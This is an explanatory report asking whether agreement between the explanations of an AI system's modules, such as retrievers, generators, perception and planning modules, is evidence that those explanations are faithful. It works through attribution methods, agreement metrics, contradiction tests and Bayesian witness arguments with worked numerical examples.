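# Does agreement between the explanations of an AI system's modules show that they are faithful?

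## What is a modular AI system, and when is an explanation of it faithful?

A modular AI system consists of several parts, called modules, that each do their own job and pass their results on. A module can be a neural network of any size or an ordinary program. The result one module passes to the next is an intermediate output. People who work with language models often call such systems compound AI systems. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, describe a compound AI system by its language models, its other components and the design that connects them.

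By their account, the most common design is retrieval-augmented generation, which answers questions using documents. A retriever turns the user's question and each passage in a collection into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts on similar topics. It then picks the few passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. A generator, which is a language model, writes an answer from the question and the chosen passages. The list of chosen passages is the intermediate output.

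Self-driving cars have traditionally used a longer chain of modules. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists them as perception, localisation, prediction, planning and control, and says the main advantage of this design is that engineers can find the module at fault when the car errs. The robotaxi company Waymo has partly moved away from this design. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) criticises the old collection of specialised detectors as "modular spaghetti" that becomes unmaintainable at scale. Waymo now uses fewer, larger models, but it has kept a separate layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Systems therefore differ in how modular they are, and also in what passes between their modules. In the design that Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025)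 describes, the perception module sends two kinds of information to the module that produces trajectories. One is objects and other descriptions of the scene that engineers can inspect, and the other is embeddings, which are learned vectors with no ready human meaning.

The neural module network is the most literal case of a modular AI system. To check the sentence "All the dogs are black" against a picture, it runs a short program. One module finds the dogs, another keeps only the black ones, a third counts both sets, and a last step compares the two numbers. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) studies networks of this kind. Their finding and filtering modules give each candidate region of the picture a probability that it belongs in the output, and pass those probabilities to the next module. The modules learn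 from examples, typically with feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

### What an explanation can be

An explanation of an AI system is anything offered as the reason for an output. A module's explanation usually takes one of three forms.

An attribution scores each input item by how much it contributed to the output. The items depend on the module. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) explains a retriever by scoring the individual words of the question and the passage, and a generator by scoring whole passages.

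For the generator they use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings fairly among the members. To find the value of one passage, they take every combination of the other passages, run the generator with and without that passage, and record how much the probability of the answer changes. The Shapley value is the average of those changes, weighted so that every size of combination counts equally. In an invented example, a generator gives the answer "Berlin" a probability of 0.4 with no passages, 0.9 with passage A alone, 0.5 with passage B alone, and 0.9 with both. Adding A raises the probability by 0.5 when there are no other passages and by 0.4 when B is present, so A's value is 0.45. Adding B raises it by 0.1 when there are no other passages and by 0 when A is present, so B's value is 0.05. Shapley values always sum to the difference between the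 probability with all the passages and the probability with none, which here is 0.5.

Averaging over every order in which the items could arrive gives the same numbers. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use those terms to describe a variant that researchers at a US bank proposed for telling people why a model had refused them credit. The method takes a lot of compute, because ten passages make 1,024 combinations and each requires a run of the generator. For larger sets, Randl and colleagues therefore estimate the values from a sample, with ten runs per passage.

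An intermediate output can also serve as an explanation. The regions that a module marked as dogs look like a reason for the count that followed, and a list of detected objects looks like a reason for braking. These explanations need no extra computation, since the system already produces the outputs.

The remaining form is a written reason, such as a sentence a language model gives for its answer, or a chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before or alongside the answer. A citation is a very short written reason. When a generator puts [1] after a sentence, the reader assumes the sentence came from passage 1.

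### Faithful, plausible, correct

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws a distinction that later work relies on. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be one without the other, and *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives an extreme example of each. A complete copy of a model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but it would convince no one. If people were asked which features they would use themselves, and their answer were presented as the model's explanation, it would be perfectly plausible but would have nothing to do with the model.

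Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation shows how the model reasoned. They also describe an imaginary system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. The highlights would help users do better at their task by showing them when to trust the answer, but would misreport the model's reasoning every time. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, since people who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

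A correct answer is an output that is true or right for the task. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should be able to explain a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, so we can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by whether the answer is correct.

An explanation can be faithful even when the answer it explains is wrong. If a retrieved page wrongly gives Bonn as the current capital of Germany, and the generator copies the error and cites the page, the citation accurately identifies the source of a false answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) allow for this case in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) applies the same principle in a test for models that take both pictures and text. The researchers ask a model what it would answer if, say, the picture were missing. They then remove the picture and compare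 the model's answer with its prediction, so a model passes if it correctly predicts its own mistake.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026) recorded an unfaithful explanation of a correct answer in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They asked a small open model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited the passage about him. They then copied four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", into another retrieved passage, the plot summary of a Batman television episode that mentions neither the actor nor the film, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode, although the Ledger passage was still there. It had already given that answer without the four words in the episode summary, so it did not need them. On question sets drawn from Wikipedia, the citation moved to the passage with the planted words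 for between 9 and 15 per cent of the model's claims, and on a set drawn from the web for about 3 per cent.

The words had to be planted because the outputs alone would not have revealed the problem. Wallat and colleagues illustrate this with the question of Germany's capital. One model takes "Berlin" from passage 1 and cites passage 1. Another learned the answer in training, looks for a passage that fits, and also cites passage 1. A reader sees the same sentence with the same citation. For a citation to be faithful, Wallat and colleagues require that the passage influenced the statement and also supports it, which is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. Under the looser definition, citing a passage that the model used but misread is faithful. The looser definition fits modules in general better, because the support requirement doesn't apply to an attribution to a word or an image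 region.

Even the looser definition leaves open what an explanation claims. Suppose two retrieved passages both name Berlin as the capital, and an explanation cites only one of them. If the explanation is taken to mean that this passage was enough for the answer, it is right, because the generator would say Berlin with that passage alone. If it is taken to mean that the answer depended on this passage, it is wrong, because the other passage would have produced the same answer. Researchers have a standard measure for each reading, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that nobody has fully specified, and that what an explanation asserts has to be settled by how people use it. Jacovi and Goldberg, who call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", had already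 argued for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something.

### Four things called consistency

Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, surveyed the mathematical definitions of the properties that researchers want from explanations. They found that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. "Consistency", for example, has at least four uses that bear on modular systems.

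In this report, agreement means the degree to which the explanations of different modules in one system match, or at least do not contradict each other. For example, a retriever and a generator agree if the passage the retriever ranked first also gets the highest attribution in the generator. A car's planner and perception module agree if the planner's explanation for braking is a pedestrian and the perception module detected one. Agreement within a single model, for example between its answer and the reason it writes for that answer, is called self-consistency.

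Another comparison applies different explanation methods to the same module. Randl and colleagues mention an earlier study by Fernando and others that applied several methods to a single neural retriever and found that they gave substantially different lists of the most important words. If two lists conflict, at most one can be a full account of the retriever, though both may be partly right.

Another criterion is stability, meaning that a method gives the same explanation when it is run again. Shapley values estimated from a random sample of combinations differ a little from run to run, and Randl and colleagues average many such estimates partly to reduce this variation. Some researchers also use the term for consistency when the model or the input changes. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) reports two tests by Ding and Koehn in which an attribution method is considered more faithful if its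 scores stay steady across differently configured models and slightly altered inputs. Stability alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method that always highlighted the first sentence of a text, whatever the model did with it, would be perfectly stable.

The last use has an exact definition, given by Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*. They call an explanation method consistent if inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. In their example, a classifier names the type of landscape in a photograph. If it labels one picture savannah with the explanation "contains a zebra", it should also label other pictures with that explanation savannah. The score for an input is the proportion of inputs sharing its explanation that get the same prediction, and the score for the whole system is the average over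 the inputs that turn up in practice. A related property, sufficiency, requires the classifier to label any picture with a zebra in it savannah, even if the explanation given for that picture is "contains a baobab tree".

Some methods automatically satisfy Dasgupta and colleagues' definition. One is SHAP, a popular family of attributions modelled on Shapley values. Its scores for an input always sum to the model's output minus a constant, so inputs with identical scores must have identical outputs. Two modules' explanations could therefore each be perfectly consistent in this sense and still contradict each other.

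### Faithful to the parts, faithful to the whole

Randl and colleagues observe that earlier work explained the retriever or the generator, but not how the two interact. That leaves a gap, because faithful explanations of the individual modules do not necessarily give a faithful explanation of the whole system.

Suppose that, for the question "What is the capital of Germany today?", the word "today" made the retriever rank passage A first, and passage A did most to raise the generator's probability of "Berlin". Both explanations may be accurate, but together they suggest that the system answered "Berlin" because the question contained "today", and that may be false. Without that word, the retriever would have put another passage in A's place, quite possibly one that also names Berlin. The generator's attribution misses this because it measures the effect of removing passage A without replacing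 it, while the retriever always supplies a replacement.

An explanation can also be faithful to the whole system without identifying which module responded to a change in the input, as "If 'Germany' is replaced with 'France' in the question, the answer changes" can be.

The explanation of a neural module network as a whole is its program, which people read as a description of what each module did. In one of Subramanian and colleagues' examples, the network gets the answer right although the module for finding dogs misses one, because that module has taken over part of the filtering module's job. An attribution for the dog-finding module could still be faithful if it correctly showed which parts of the picture drove the module's output. The program would be unfaithful, though, since no module did the step "find the dogs". Subramanian and colleagues test for this by comparing each module's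 output with regions that human annotators marked. Using human answers is reasonable here, although Jacovi and Goldberg warn against relying on them, because the modules' names imply what each module does, and checking this requires knowing where the dogs are.

In Waymo's system, the part that produces the car's trajectory receives a readable list of objects and also embeddings, which are vectors that people cannot read. An explanation that mentions only the objects can describe every one correctly and still leave out any influence the embeddings had on the trajectory.

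## How can the explanations of different modules be compared?

The modules of one system take different inputs and do different jobs, so their explanations rarely use the same terms. A retriever's attribution may score words, while a generator's may score whole passages. A car's perception module marks regions of an image, while its planner might explain braking with a sentence about a pedestrian. To compare two such explanations, researchers must first restate both in terms of something they have in common, such as the same passages, object or original inputs.

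*How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) gives conditions for comparing explanations that different methods produce for a single model, and these conditions also apply to modules. The explanations must have the same goal, so an explanation of one decision cannot be compared with an explanation of a model's general behaviour. The comparison also needs a transformation that puts the explanations into a comparable form, a metric for the distance between them, and a tolerance for how much distance still counts as agreement.

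Two modules never have quite the same goal. A retriever's explanation covers why a passage ranked first, while a generator's covers why the answer was "Berlin". The two explanations can therefore be compared only on a narrower question that both cover, such as which passages mattered most.

The choice of transformation can determine whether two modules' explanations agree. Suppose a retriever's attribution gives two words in passage A the scores +3 and −3, and two words in passage B the scores +1 and +1. To get a score for each passage, we could add up the word scores, which gives 0 for A and 2 for B. We could also add up their absolute values, which gives 6 for A and 2 for B. If the generator relied mostly on passage A, the explanations disagree under the first method and agree under the second.

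### Comparing scores over shared items

Once both modules have a score for every item on the same list, measuring their agreement is simple arithmetic. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) introduced six measures for comparing two explanations of one model, based on what practitioners consider a disagreement. The same formulas also work for comparing explanations of two modules.

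The simplest is top-k overlap, where k is a number the researcher chooses:

top-k overlap = (number of items in the top k of both lists) ÷ k

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, rank items by the absolute value of their scores. If four inputs have the scores 0.1, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.2, the second input ranks first.

Kendall's tau takes the whole order into account. It looks at every possible pair of items. A pair is concordant if both lists put the same item ahead, and discordant if they put different items ahead. When there are no ties:

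tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ (all pairs)

Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If a retriever ranks four passages 1, 2, 3, 4 and a generator's attribution ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, the rankings differ only in the order of passages 1 and 2. Five of the six pairs of passages are therefore concordant and one is discordant, so tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67.

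For the same two lists, top-1 overlap is 0 and top-2 overlap is 1. The right measure depends on the purpose of the comparison. Top-2 overlap is useful for checking whether both modules relied on the same two passages, in either order. Top-1 overlap is more useful for checking a system that shows readers a single citation.

Chance also produces some agreement. Two random orderings of four passages have an average top-2 overlap of one half, as do two random orderings of ten passages for top-5. Tau averages zero for random orderings, but it varies a lot on short lists. Of the 24 possible orderings of four passages, four have at most one discordant pair with the retriever's list, so a random ordering reaches a tau of 0.67 or more one time in six. Researchers can therefore learn very little from a single question and need to average over many.

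Measures that ignore signs can miss a conflict between explanations. A passage can have a large negative attribution in the generator, meaning that it made the answer less likely, and still rank first by size. If the retriever selected that passage, the two modules would seem to agree on it even though it counted against the generator's answer. Schwarzschild and colleagues give an example of two lists whose scores have the same sizes but not always the same signs. The rank correlation between the sizes is 1.00, while the ordinary correlation between the scores is −0.83. Sign agreement, another of the six measures, counts an item only if both lists have it in the top k with the same sign.

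A comparison over shared items also leaves out items that only one module processes. A retriever may score thousands of passages but pass only a few to the generator. An agreement score such as WARG, which Randl and colleagues designed for retrievers and generators, therefore can't show whether the generator would have relied on a passage that the retriever left out.

### Comparing statements in a common language

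A program can check whether two modules' explanations contradict each other if both are in a language with fixed meanings. It can therefore compare explanations written as sentences, such as "braking for a pedestrian", which have no scores to rank.

An IBM patent application, *Semantic Consistency of Explanations in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Venkateswaran, Padhi and colleagues, 2021), describes a way to compare the explanations of modules in series. Each module passes its output to the next and also produces an explanation, a list of logical conditions with one for each item in the data. In its example, the items are transactions at a university. One module looks for large transactions involving a teacher, and its condition for each item is "the amount is at least T and a party is a teacher". Another looks for large transactions involving a student, and its condition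 is the same with "student" in place of "teacher". A large transaction between a teacher and a student makes both conditions true, while one between two teachers makes only the teacher condition true.

The system compares the explanations of every pair of modules item by item, including modules that are not next to each other in the series. It marks an item as a possible inconsistency when the two conditions contradict each other, or when the two modules' outputs for that item have nothing in common. The pair's inconsistency score is the share of items marked, so 4 marked items out of 20 give a score of 0.2.

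Some of these will be false alarms. For example, if no transaction in the data reaches T, both conditions are false for every item and both modules output nothing. The score is then 1.0, although both modules and both explanations are correct. The next step therefore looks for a harmless cause in the input data and, if it finds one, resets the score to zero. The whole method depends on this step, but the application only suggests using machine learning or statistical analysis to recognise such a cause, without explaining how.

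The system then checks the remaining scores against a threshold. It might react if any pair of modules scores above 0.5, or if more than five pairs score above 0.2. When the scores are too high, it logs the two modules and the input that caused the conflict. The log goes to a human administrator, or into the training data so that the application learns to handle similar inputs better.

The administrator can't tell from a high score what went wrong. As Venkateswaran and colleagues point out, explanations can conflict because one of them misdescribes how its module reached its output, or because a module produced the wrong output. Only the first is a failure of faithfulness. A low score doesn't show that the explanations are faithful either. If two modules' explanations always read "the amount is at least T", they would never conflict, whatever the modules had really responded to. The application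 contains worked examples but no experiments. The US patent office granted the patent to the IT services company Kyndryl in 2022, and granted it a second one with the same title in 2023.

Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, built and tested a system for self-driving cars that also looks for conflicts between statements. It covers the vision system, the lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) and "tactics", which means braking, steering and power.

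A program first translates each part's output into short symbolic statements. The lidar's statements might say that an object is large and moving, and those for tactics that the car is going fast and straight ahead. Each part has its own "reasonableness monitor", which checks the statements against common-sense rules and labels them reasonable or unreasonable, with reasons. Under one rule, it is reasonable for an object to be moving if it is an animal. If no rule supports a statement, the monitor labels it unreasonable, and the part's output is given less weight but not discarded.

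An "explanation synthesizer" then collects the verdicts. If they conflict, it builds an argument tree, which lays out the conditions that must hold for a goal to be met. The goals, in order of priority, are passenger safety, how safe the passenger feels, comfort, and efficiency. Gilpin implemented only the first. The passenger counts as safe if the car keeps the same speed and direction from one moment to the next and there is no threat at either moment. A threat is an object that is large, moving and near, so an object that lacks any one of these properties is not a threat.

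Gilpin tested the system on a simulation of a March 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was crossing a road with a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar and lidar detected the pedestrian about six seconds before the impact, but its software classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. In the simulation, the vision monitor flagged the three labels for one object as unreasonable and recommended discounting them. The lidar monitor recommended avoiding a large moving object, and the tactics monitor recommended carrying on. The synthesizer determined that the lidar's object met the definition of a threat and concluded that the car should veer and slow down.

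The simulator couldn't show a person walking with a bicycle, so Gilpin adjusted the lidar data by hand and set the vision output to switch between the three labels. The result shows that the rules give a sensible verdict on the events in the accident report, but not how often they would do so on the road.

A larger test used nuScenes, a set of driving recordings from Boston and Singapore with carefully checked labels. The labels contain no mistakes, so Gilpin added errors to about half of the objects in each frame, either giving an object the wrong label or changing its recorded size by up to two standard deviations. The table shows averages over ten runs on 18,538 labelled objects.

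| How the system handled the monitors' verdicts | Correct | False alarms | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported every error that any monitor found | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Always preferred one part, chosen arbitrarily | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Put passenger safety first | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

Putting safety first therefore cut missed errors by about three quarters. But the test only measures how well the system finds wrong outputs. One of the added errors relabeled a pedestrian as a traffic cone, and the monitor flagged the cone as too tall. That is a good reason to distrust the label, but it doesn't explain how a vision system produced it. In this case no vision system did, because the error was added for the test. The monitors' explanations justify accepting or rejecting an output, so they can agree perfectly without describing anything that happened inside the modules.

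The method also needs the parts to report on the same things. If their information does not overlap, the synthesizer can only summarise it, and a summary without contradictions does not show that the parts agree. Monitors from 2026 use large neural models for part of the comparison. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) compares the action a scene requires with the car's actual motion, and *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) compares a driving model's stated reasoning with its trajectory.

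### Does making explanations match remove evidence?

A designer who finds two explanations in conflict can change them until they agree. Whether this removes evidence depends on what the designer changes.

Making modules use the same vocabulary does little harm. Venkateswaran and colleagues note that different developers may have built the modules at different times, and that inconsistent terms can then cause false alarms. If one module's explanations refer to "clients" and another's to "customers", settling on one word removes a false alarm. Venkateswaran and colleagues also suggest that the system might automatically train the application to produce formally consistent explanations. This is riskier, because a module could learn to write explanations that match another module's without changing how it reaches its outputs. The inconsistency score would then be low whether or not the explanations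 were faithful, and the conflict would be visible only in the original log.

*Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI*, by Dix, Turchi and colleagues, considers the related problem of keeping a single system's explanations consistent over time. It lists four strategies. The system can highlight an inconsistency with an earlier explanation or explain the inconsistency, both of which keep the conflict visible. It can also treat earlier explanations as constraints on later decisions, or turn an earlier explanation into a rule that decides similar cases instead of the model. Such a rule makes the explanation faithful for those cases because it now decides them, but this is not evidence that the explanation was faithful when the system first gave it.

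Schwarzschild and colleagues trained small neural networks both to predict accurately and to make two attribution methods agree about each prediction. They measured agreement as the share of pairs of features that both methods rank in the same order. On housing data that the network had not seen in training, agreement between the two methods rose from 87 to 96 per cent. Agreement between two other methods, which were not used in the training, rose from 56 to 79 per cent. On a data set about electricity, training for agreement lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The experiment compared methods applied to one model, but the same problem would arise if two modules were trained to agree.

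The researchers then tested whether the explanations had become uninformative by adding random inputs, useless for prediction, and counting how often one appeared among an explanation's top five. With LIME, a common attribution method, this happened 11.8 per cent of the time for ordinary networks on the electricity data and 9.1 per cent for the networks trained to agree. Ranking the inputs at random would have put a useless one in the top five more than 98 per cent of the time. The explanations still separated useless inputs from useful ones, though the test doesn't check whether they ranked the useful ones correctly. Unlike the rise in agreement, this result counts as evidence, because the researchers trained the networks to agree but not to pass this test.

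### Passing attributions back through the series

Attributions can also be passed back from each module to the one before it, until they all refer to the system's original inputs. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) presents a method for this called DeepSHAP, renamed G-DeepSHAP in the 2022 journal version. One application is lending, where a bank's model may use a credit score produced by another company's model. Explaining the bank's model alone shows a rejected applicant that the credit score was important, but not what determined the score. The companies won't share their models, so nobody can explain the whole series at once.

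With DeepSHAP, they only need to share attributions. The bank works out how much the credit score contributed to its decision and sends that number to the credit company. The credit company divides the number among its own inputs and sends the results back. All the companies must measure against the same baselines, which are reference cases such as other applicants. The rule for dividing is:

attribution of an input = (attribution the next module gave to this module's output) × (input's contribution to this module's output ÷ total change in that output from the baseline)

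For example, one module might compute s = 2a + b and a second might compute output = 3s + c. If a, b and c are all 1 and their baselines are 0, then s is 3 and the output is 10. The second module's attribution gives 9 to s and 1 to c. In the first module, a contributes 2 of the 3 units of s and b contributes 1, so a gets 6 of the 9 and b gets 3. Substituting the first formula into the second gives output = 6a + 3b + c, which confirms these attributions.

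The scores add up to 10 at both stages, 9 + 1 for the second module and 6 + 3 + 1 for the original inputs. Chen and colleagues prove that the totals always match as long as each module's own attributions add up to the change in its output. The totals match because the rule only divides up the numbers it receives. The credit company could return 0 for a and 9 for b, and the total would still be 10. A matching total therefore doesn't show whether the attributions are faithful.

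The division is exact when every module is linear, as in this example, and approximate otherwise. Suppose instead that the first module computes s = a + b, and the second outputs s − 1 if that is positive and 0 if not. With a = 2, b = 1 and a baseline of 0, the output is 2. The rule assigns two thirds of this, or 1.33, to a and the other 0.67 to b. The true Shapley values for the whole system are 1.5 and 0.5, which also add up to 2. Alone, a produces an output of 1 and b produces 0, but the rule doesn't account for this difference because it uses only their shares of s.

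Chen and colleagues tested the attributions by replacing the inputs that had the highest attributions with baseline values and measuring how far the output moved, which is called an ablation test. They built a simulated lending system in which a fraud model and a credit model fed a bank's model, and ablated the top 5 of its 22 inputs. DeepSHAP did about as well as the best methods that need access to every model, and ran far faster. It also revealed inputs that the scores had hidden, such as how recently an applicant had been late with a payment. Chen and colleagues still recommend DeepSHAP mainly for debugging and for finding leads to investigate, and suggest more exact methods or simpler models for high-stakes decisions.

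Small errors can also build up along a series of modules. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) studies companies that each explain their own model with a local linear explanation, the best straight-line approximation of the model near a given input. Each company estimates its explanation from a limited number of queries, which introduces some error. The companies then multiply their explanations along the chain. The researchers prove that, if the models are smooth and the errors are random and independent, the upper bound on the combined explanation's error grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

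They also ran simulations with small neural networks and compared each combined explanation with an end-to-end one. The two became less alike as the chain grew longer and as each model took input from more suppliers. Someone trying to get a decision reversed would have had to change more about themselves if they followed the combined explanation than if they followed the end-to-end one. Unlike a matching total, a match between these two explanations is informative, because they can differ. But computing an end-to-end explanation requires access to every module, which the companies in the lending example would not allow.

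## Why would agreement count as evidence of faithfulness?

If two explanations contradict each other about the same fact, at least one of them is false. Suppose a retriever's explanation lists A, B and C as the passages it gave the generator, while the generator's explanation attributes the answer to passage D, which it lists as one of the retriever's passages. At least one of these explanations is unfaithful, and we can tell this without looking inside either module.

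Explanations that don't contradict each other have passed a test that they could have failed, which is some evidence that they are faithful. How much evidence depends on how often unfaithful explanations would fail. Let p be the probability, before the comparison, that both explanations are faithful, and let c be the probability of a contradiction if they are not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

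probability that both are faithful, given no contradiction = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × (1 − c))

If p is 0.5 and c is 0.9, finding no contradiction raises the probability to 0.91. If c is 0.1, it rises only to 0.53.

Explanations of different modules usually have a low c because they rarely concern the same fact. If the retriever ranked passage A first and the generator relied mostly on passage B, their explanations have a top-1 overlap of 0, but both can be true. A low overlap or a low Kendall's tau therefore doesn't show that either explanation is false. The facts that both explanations do concern are mostly about the intermediate output. Engineers can often check those facts in the system's records and see which explanation is wrong when they disagree.

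### What a contradiction leaves open

Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, point out that a contradiction between written explanations doesn't show whether the fault lies in the explanations or in the model. In their example, a model answers questions about a picture and gives a reason for each answer. Asked whether there is an animal in the picture, it answers yes, because there is a dog. Asked whether it can see a husky in the same picture, it answers no, because there is no dog. One of the reasons may misdescribe how the model reached its answer. But they may both be faithful, if the model recognised the dog while processing the first question and missed it while processing the second.

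The two reasons contradict each other about the picture, but as explanations they are about the model, which can detect a dog on one occasion and not on another. The same can happen between modules. If a car's planner gives a pedestrian as its reason for braking and the perception module's object list contains none, the planner may have responded to the embeddings it received along with the list. The argument from contradiction therefore works only when both explanations are about the same event inside the system.

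Camburu and colleagues also measured how easily they could get a model to give contradictory reasons. The model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and writes a reason for its judgement. For each reason, a program generated contradictory versions, for example by deleting the word "not". For each of these versions, a second model then generated a new input that might lead the first model to write it. Starting from 9,824 test examples, they found 1,044 pairs of contradictory reasons. In one pair, the model wrote "Snowboarding is done outside" for one input about a man snowboarding in midair and "Snowboarding is not done outside" for another.

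After removing duplicates and allowing for unrealistic inputs, the researchers estimated that about 443 distinct pairs remained, a success rate of 4.5 per cent. They found no contradictions when they searched by hand. A system's explanations may therefore seem free of contradictions only because nobody has searched hard enough, which corresponds to a low c in the formula above.

They didn't investigate which fault caused the contradictions, but the model's design offers a clue. One module writes the reason, and a second chooses the answer from that reason alone. When the first module wrote that snowboarding is not done outside, the second did base its answer on that sentence. The reason was therefore faithful to the second step, and the mistake was in the first module.

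Two explanations can also differ and both be correct. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Camburu shows that a prediction often has more than one correct explanation in terms of its inputs. For example, if two passages both name Berlin as the capital, one explanation might list the first passage and another the second. These explanations contradict each other only if each claims to be complete.

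A contradiction is still a good reason to investigate. In *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, Trpin and Justin simulate agents that treat a drop in coherence as a sign that something has gone wrong, even when they can't tell what. Similarly, an engineer who finds that two modules' explanations conflict has reason to examine both modules and both explanations, but not to choose one explanation over the other.

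### The argument from witnesses

In the argument from contradiction, agreement shows only that the explanations have passed a test. A second argument treats agreement as positive evidence, as a court does when witnesses agree. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis made this argument in 1946, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. Lewis imagined witnesses who are not very reliable but who independently tell the same story. Unless they are telling the truth, he wrote, "this agreement is highly unlikely". A witness who makes up a story has a huge number to choose from, so two witnesses are very unlikely to make up the same one.

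To apply this to modules, take two explanations that each either list passage A among the things the system relied on or leave it out. Before we see them, the probability that the system relied on A is 0.5. If the system did rely on A, each explanation lists it with probability 0.8. If not, each lists it with probability 0.2. When one explanation lists A, Bayes' rule gives:

probability that the system relied on A = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

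The other cases are easier to calculate with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the system relied on A than if it didn't. For one explanation that lists A, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. Because the starting probability is 0.5, the new probability is ratio ÷ (ratio + 1), which is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.80 again. The ratios of independent explanations multiply, so two that both list A have a combined ratio of 16, which raises the probability to 16 ÷ 17, or 0.94.

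Now suppose that, half of the time, the second explanation copies the first. Once the first has listed A, the second lists it with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if the system relied on A, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if it didn't. The second explanation's ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, the combined ratio is 6, and the probability that the system relied on A is 6 ÷ 7, or 0.86. If the second always copies the first, its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.80. If each explanation lists A half of the time whatever the system did, both ratios are 1 and the probability stays at 0.50.

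The next table also shows how often each pair would agree over many questions, whether both list A or both leave it out. Two independent explanations that are each right 80 per cent of the time agree 68 per cent of the time, because both are right 64 per cent of the time and both are wrong 4 per cent of the time.

| The two explanations | Probability that the system relied on A, if both list it | How often they agree |
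|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 80% of the time | 0.94 | 68% |
| The same, but the second copies the first half of the time | 0.86 | 84% |
| The same, but the second always copies the first | 0.80 | 100% |
| Each lists A half of the time, whatever the truth | 0.50 | 50% |
| Each lists A nine times in ten, whatever the truth | 0.50 | 82% |

The pair whose agreement is the strongest evidence of faithfulness agrees less often than every other pair except the one that guesses at random. A high agreement score therefore can't establish faithfulness by itself. Averaging over many questions would distinguish a score of 68 per cent from one of 50, but a score of 84 per cent could come from copying or from two independent explanations that are each right 91 per cent of the time. Two explanations that list almost everything would score nearly as high.

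Lewis's point about the number of possible stories also applies here. Suppose the system relied mainly on one of ten passages, each equally probable beforehand. Each explanation names the right passage with probability 0.4, and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. If two independent explanations name the same passage, it is the right one with probability 0.8.

Agreement counts as evidence here because mistaken explanations are scattered across the passages. If they all named the first passage in the list, and two explanations agreed on that passage, the probability that the system had relied on it would be only 0.24.

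### The two conditions

Agreement therefore counts as evidence of faithfulness under two conditions. First, each explanation must be more likely to list an item if the system relied on that item than if it didn't. Second, when one explanation wrongly lists an item, the other must be no more likely than usual to make the same mistake.

*What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) states the second condition exactly, as conditional independence. Once we know whether the system relied on passage A, learning what one explanation contains must give us no further information about the other. Explanations that meet this condition can still be correlated, just as two good witnesses to the same event tend to agree because both are responding to what happened. In the first row of the table, the second explanation lists A half of the time overall, but 68 per cent of the time when the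 first does. A correlation between two modules' explanations is therefore not a sign of copying. To detect shared errors, researchers need cases in which they already know what the system relied on.

The second condition can be partly met. Olsson notes that when one report slightly influences another, their agreement is weaker evidence but still counts, as with the explanation that copies half of the time. He also requires that the reports not be completely reliable, since agreement can't make a witness who is never wrong more credible.

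In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), Bovens and Hartmann describe two ways witnesses can lose their independence. In their murder story, one source reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but this is little evidence that they are true if the sources met and agreed on the story, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the rest.

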